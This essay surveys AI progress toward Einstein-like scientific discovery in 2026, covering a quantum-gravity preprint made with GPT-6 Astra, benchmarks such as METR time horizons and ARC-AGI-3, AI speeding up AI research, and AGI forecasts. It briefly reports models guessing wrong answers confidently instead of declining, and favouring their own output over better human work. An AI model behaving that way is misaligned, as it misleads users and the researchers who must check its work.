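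Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, proposed a way round this in November. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) considers a region called a causal diamond, which is defined by two events, one later than the other. The diamond contains every place and moment at which a signal from the first event could be relayed to the second, and rays of light form its boundary.

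Einstein's equations constrain what can happen on such a boundary. Chandrasekaran first solves these constraints without quantum mechanics, leaving a smaller set of quantities that can vary freely, and then applies the quantum rules to those. Unlike the usual approximations, his method doesn't have to assume a background spacetime. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds together and sums over everything that could happen on the boundaries they share.

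His main check concerns two gravitons that appear and then annihilate each other. The usual approximation gives infinity, but he gets a finite formula by doing the whole sum before approximating. An integral unrelated to gravity shows how this can happen. The integral of *G*/(*k*(1 + *Gk*)) over all *k* from 1 upward is *G* ln(1 + 1/*G*), or about 0.046 if *G* is 0.01. But approximating for small *G* first changes the integrand to *G*/*k*, whose integral is infinite.

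The preprint also recovers some results that physicists expect from any theory of quantum gravity. It gives the known formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to the area of its horizon, and a small correction that Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. At large scales it gives Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections. The construction starts from general relativity, so failing to recover them would have been a serious failure. The construction covers only gravity in empty space, without matter.

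Chandrasekaran writes that he developed "several of the calculations and proofs" with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens, roughly a fifteenth of the number the agents wrote while formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. He does not say in the preprint who had the guiding idea, but physicists were already working on the subject. He had studied boundaries made of light rays for years, and *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*, which other physicists posted in July, describes their study as a promising and busy field.

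Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that in October, while discussing another project, the OpenAI researcher described a way of working in which the scientist picks the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while agents calculate, explore alternatives and criticise the arguments.

Physicists reacted coolly. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, Jonathan Oppenheim wrote that the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He had also asked Claude to review it, and Claude listed more than ten faults. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer found no testable hypotheses in it. Nirmalya Kajuri was kinder about the effort, saying the paper contains work that would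 once have taken years.

Woit dismissed the paper as worthless in a comment because he had seen thousands of similar claims come to nothing. His prediction may well turn out right, but it doesn't help us find where this paper goes wrong.

The most specific objections come from a critic whose analysis the Russian technology site iXBT summarises. In general relativity, the laws must not depend on how one labels points in space and time. The critic says Chandrasekaran takes this requirement as an axiom but never shows that a consistent theory satisfying all his axioms exists. This would be a serious gap, because he uses the requirement to show that a causal diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent states. The critic also doubts that Chandrasekaran's initial classical solution leads to only one quantum theory.

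The preprint comes closest so far to belonging in category C, but it doesn't yet qualify. It combines existing tools with the standard rules of quantum mechanics and introduces no principle comparable to the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. If it holds up, most of the credit for the framework will probably go to Chandrasekaran, with Astra as a very productive collaborator.

### Who marks the answer?

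In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so would count as AGI. Deutsch said he thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. But nobody has said how we would know whether a model had solved it.

Lean can check a mathematical proof, and in mathematics a proof settles the matter. For a physical theory, it can check only that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, and Craig remarks that much more than that can go wrong. A consistent theory can still describe a universe other than ours. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, points out that physicists already have elaborate candidates in string theory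 and loop quantum gravity but lack an experiment that would choose between them.

Einstein could check each version of his theory against the unexplained shift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, and one version failed. Nobody has a comparable number for quantum gravity, because its effects should become strong at energies about a thousand trillion times those of the largest collider.

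Observing black holes doesn't help much either. For one as heavy as the sun, the main term in the entropy is about 10⁷⁷, and the correction that Chandrasekaran reproduced is less than a thousand. Astronomers cannot measure even the main term. His result agrees with Sen's, which is worth knowing, but neither calculation has been tested against observation.

This also makes it hard to train models for this work, because reasoning training needs checkable answers. Shalyt and colleagues suggest a system that works in the opposite direction to Lean. A model would propose temporary axioms, derive their consequences with algebra software, and revise the axioms whenever it met a contradiction or a conflict with data. Such a system could quickly reject bad theories, but it could not choose between two consistent theories that agree with all existing measurements.

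Some physicists see the lack of a clear target as the bigger obstacle. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* quotes several South African researchers on how Yang–Mills differs from quantum gravity. Vishnu Jejjala said that for Yang–Mills the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check every line. Jonathan Shock noted that quantum gravity lacks even an agreed statement of what to prove.

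### Are the easy revolutions over?

If physics has become harder, the empty cell may be weak evidence about AI. Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that the age of simple, experimentally testable theories has ended. Humans have not produced a theory comparable to general relativity in recent decades either. On this view, a sped-up Einstein starting today might also leave the cell empty, however good his ideas were.

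They think it is too early to conclude this and propose a way to find out. Researchers could give AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether the systems invent simple theories of them, or they could run the Einstein test. If AI systems pass such tests but still find nothing comparable in the real world, the obstacle is probably physics, whereas if they fail even where a simple theory certainly exists, AI is at least part of the obstacle.

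The results so far weakly suggest that the limitation is AI itself. Leading models of spring 2026 fully passed only about a quarter of their attempts in the invented worlds, even though the laws there were much simpler than Einstein's. The historical models were too small for their failures to be strong evidence.

The tests also need to control for difficulty, because an artificial world is designed to have enough clues for finding its law, while the real world may not have enough. Researchers could remove clues step by step and see how quickly the models, and some human physicists, stop finding the law.

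Physics also seems to have clues left. No accepted theory explains why galaxies rotate as if they contained far more matter than we can see, why neutrinos have mass, which the original Standard Model did not include, or why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. These anomalies are at least as conspicuous as Mercury's drift was in 1900, and a model can read all the published data on them.

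A third possibility is that the remaining theories are too hard for humans. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, suggested this at a conference in March, comparing people to cats, which will never understand chess. He predicted that AI could give physics "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one" (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that the essence of physics is asking good questions, which only people do so far. But both men thought AI might learn to do this within ten years.

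If Schwartz is right, better minds would get results even without new experiments. Kevin Goldstein of Wits University in Johannesburg, whom Head Topics also quotes, expects the best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years. But he thinks a theory of quantum gravity is highly unlikely soon, because nobody can easily do experiments at the energies where it matters.

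## How far are current systems from an all-round thinker, and is the gap closing?

A superintelligence has to be good at almost all intellectual work, not only mathematics and physics. Aaronson gave his imagined AI this breadth by adding the abilities of von Neumann, Jane Austen and others to Einstein's. AI companies sell general models, so researchers can test one model on many kinds of work and see where it fails.

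### Paid work

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that a professional has already completed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where they rate the AI's work at least as good. An agent therefore gets no credit for doing only most of a job well.

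| Published | Agent | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | about 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic published the November figures when it released Fable 5.2. A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is very fast, even though part of it came from better supporting software the Center had given the agents by mid-2026 rather than from the models.

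Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

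The models' faults on the research tasks matter more than their average results in judging how close they are to an Einstein. They reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. A thinker who can't recognise the better of two answers gains little from producing answers faster, which was also the problem with Davis's mediocre physicist of 1910.

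A third test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, covers 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads, passing 45.9% of the tasks. It scores 77.4% on a separate measure that apparently gives credit for unfinished work.

### Games without instructions

A model can do well on professional tasks because it has read about thousands like them. ARC-AGI-3 tries to prevent this by using small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning by experiment. People could solve every game when the test came out in 2026, while the best score among leading models was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to R&D World.

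ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra has since scored as high as 99.9%, but the result depends heavily on what the testers let the model remember. In the standard set-up, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. At the same effort setting, Astra scored 54.8% with notes alone and 99.9% with the extra memory. Its best score with notes alone was 62.7%, at a higher setting. So written notes are a poor substitute for remembering one's own reasoning, which is a bad sign for a model that would have to work on one problem for years.

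Astra also learned the games with less trial and error than people did, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels and about half as many on average. For this comparison, ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

Astra wrote its notes in a terse private notation, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When testers let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program that found routes, then added the combat rules and the patrols' movements. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Pinker described Einstein as manipulating equations, and Astra showed a modest version of the same skill, using symbols it invented.

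ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games are also easier than research, because they always obey fixed rules and have a goal. Still, the jump suggests that the experiments on invented physics from spring 2026 are already out of date. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two of the three models in those experiments failed at the games.

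### Predicting and guessing

Forecasting the news is a good test of breadth because the questions range widely and nobody can look up the answers. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* put the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. The result weakens the idea that models can't exercise judgement, though forecasting is an unusual kind of judgement because events eventually show who was right.

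Models are less good at admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they don't know. In November GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Since the rate varies so much between companies, guessing probably results from how they train their models rather than being inherent to language models. But a confident guess in physics can waste years of work, so a model that guesses on half the questions it can't answer needs somebody to check its work.

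### Jagged ability

People in the field call a system "jagged" when it is superhuman at one task and poor at another that looks much like it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its own researchers' use of AI agents, found that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents did well at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) but still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

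A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could certainly read a clock, but AI models have struggled to. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* describes a Stanford report in which models often confused the hour hand with the minute hand. Training on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks helped only with familiar designs. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be able to tell the time.

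The weaknesses of the newest models are harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" that. Mollick asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It read Auden's published scholarship, annotated the poems with his opinions, and made no major errors that Mollick could find. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but it had not noticed any of them itself.

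Mollick also had Fable choose and carry out a research project. The study found that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, apparently without a comparable rise in real business activity. Mollick thought the design was clever and better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper was 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything.

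The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint more bluntly about a rival model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he describes it as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

Uneven abilities do not by themselves show that AI is on the wrong path. Pinker pointed out that Einstein was not a genius in many areas, and a machine that was hopeless at literature could still be a great physicist. Its weaknesses would be a reason not to call it a superintelligence, but that is a weaker objection than Pinker's claim that AI is heading in the wrong direction.

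Some weaknesses matter much more than others. Misreading clocks would not stop a machine from rediscovering relativity, but failing to see which of its ideas is best probably would. The weaknesses researchers now report are mostly in this kind of judgement. A likely shared cause is that reasoning training needs checkable answers, and no program can reliably check whether a paper is too long or an idea is worth pursuing. If this is the main cause, making models bigger will not fix the problem quickly, and AI developers will need another way to teach judgement.

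Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as people do on intelligence tests, which is also evidence for a general ability underneath the unevenness. This pattern lets Epoch AI combine scores on many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone but trails Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. These differences are fairly small compared with the gains both models have made on their predecessors. Pinker's comparison of the general factor to a magazine's overall rating for cars also fits Epoch's index, and Hong's test shows how much such a rating can leave out.

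### How long a task can AI do?

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half of the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

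p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success and β says how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. To find the task length for 80% success, divide *h* by 4^(1/β), so with β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They have recently been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On 20 November METR published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models did much worse when success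 required judgement. When asked to design new tests for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The horizon estimates are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a January update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of those would take a person eight hours or more. That is not many for judging models that can work for days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make any single horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

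*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold improvements.

Agents have much shorter time horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks up to about nine minutes long at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark trends imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than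 the trend predicts.

OpenAI's published success rates help explain how he and METR can both be right. The lower half of this table comes from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's success rates at the two task lengths it reports. Two points give only a rough curve, especially for tasks much shorter than two hours.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
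| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (fitted) | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success (fitted) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon has hardly changed. The agents have become much more likely to complete a long task but only slightly more reliable on short ones. Occasional success is enough in mathematics, because Lean can identify the proof that works. It is much less useful in a subject where nobody can easily tell the good attempt from the bad ones.

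General relativity has no meaningful place on METR's scale, which uses tasks whose human completion time somebody can estimate. Einstein took eight years to find the theory, and thousands of other physicists did not find it at all. Eight years of full-time work is about 16,000 hours, and current trends can be extended to that length. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model of early 2026, at four hours on METR's tasks. Twelve doublings at four months each would bring it to 16,000 hours in early 2030. The 50% horizon, starting from 2.2 hours at OpenAI and doubling every five months, would get there in early 2032.

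### Is progress speeding up?

If AI helps to build better AI, the trends might steepen. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this and published their conclusions on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) He adds that the acceleration is clear only when models Anthropic has not released are included.

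Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it would help competitors. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but its analysis of bottlenecks is also redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Critics point out that METR can do such work only if the company lets it in.

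The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and part of Anthropic's faster progress on the public record came from catching up with its rivals. The estimate is still the best available evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. But it covers the kind of task that models are already good at, so even doubling the pace of progress on those tasks might do little to improve the models' judgement.

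### When will it arrive?

Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg are among those who expect AGI soonest. In October The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". In November Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. He defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do the mental tasks expected of an ordinary person, and full AGI as one that can also match exceptional people.

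Outside panels expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel answered in April and May, assuming this would happen this century.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
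| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher, working under supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts | The same | Median 2050 |

The OpenAI row comes from an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The post also reports that OpenAI has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

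The different definitions explain a good part of the twenty-year gap. The panel's milestone requires AI to be good enough in every occupation, so the date depends on the occupation in which AI does worst. A system with uneven abilities might meet Legg's definition many years before the panel's. If a system had a 95% chance of being good enough in each of a hundred occupations, and these chances were independent, its chance of being good enough in all of them would be 0.6%.

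The panel answered before the summer's advances in mathematics and before METR's report, which led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told readers that it seemed an "intelligence explosion" would, unfortunately, happen in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months. Mother Jones notes that most people who worry about such risks expect them to be a few years away. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. Such a system could still be bad at most other things, because it would mainly need to be good at software and experiments.

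The forecasters also have different information and interests. Hassabis and Legg can see unreleased models, but their company sells AI. The superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but nobody has a record on questions like this one.

Sceptics who expect the present approach to stall rarely give a date. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the idea that AI will soon exceed human intelligence, but it makes no testable forecast. Naam's claim is easier to check. He accepts that AI is improving, but says its progress at real work is much slower than the charts imply, so another year of figures from OpenAI and Google should show whether he is right. Richard Sutton thinks models that cannot learn on the job are a dead end, which implies that their weaknesses in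 long projects will persist. The gap between Astra's two scores on the games fits his diagnosis, but software closed that gap without changing the model's weights.

### Aaronson and Pinker since 2025

Aaronson has quickly raised his estimate of what AI can do. In September 2025 he wrote on his blog that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his own proofs, about the limits of quantum verification. Fourteen months later he considered such help standard. In a post of 25 November 2026 he described an AI-assisted result about quantum interactive proofs that would have been among the top results of 2025, and admitted that he had almost forgotten it within days.

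In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), Pinker accepted that the dangers of AI are real but argued that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes the letter's first argument, in which Pinker refers back to his exchange with Aaronson. Pinker still objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others", and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

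He wrote about intelligence again in November in the essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. A few days later he discussed what "superintelligence" means on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026).

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that this intelligence will eventually exceed ours. He accused Pinker of thinking further gains implausible at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019. That is a little unfair, since Pinker's 2022 essay did expect better gadgets.

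The first step of Alexander's argument is hard to deny after the results of 2026. The last step assumes that progress in the fastest-improving abilities will lead to progress in the others. Pinker's description of a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others fits Epoch AI's tests quite well. But it also fits Einstein, as he said himself, so it does not rule out a machine doing what Einstein did.
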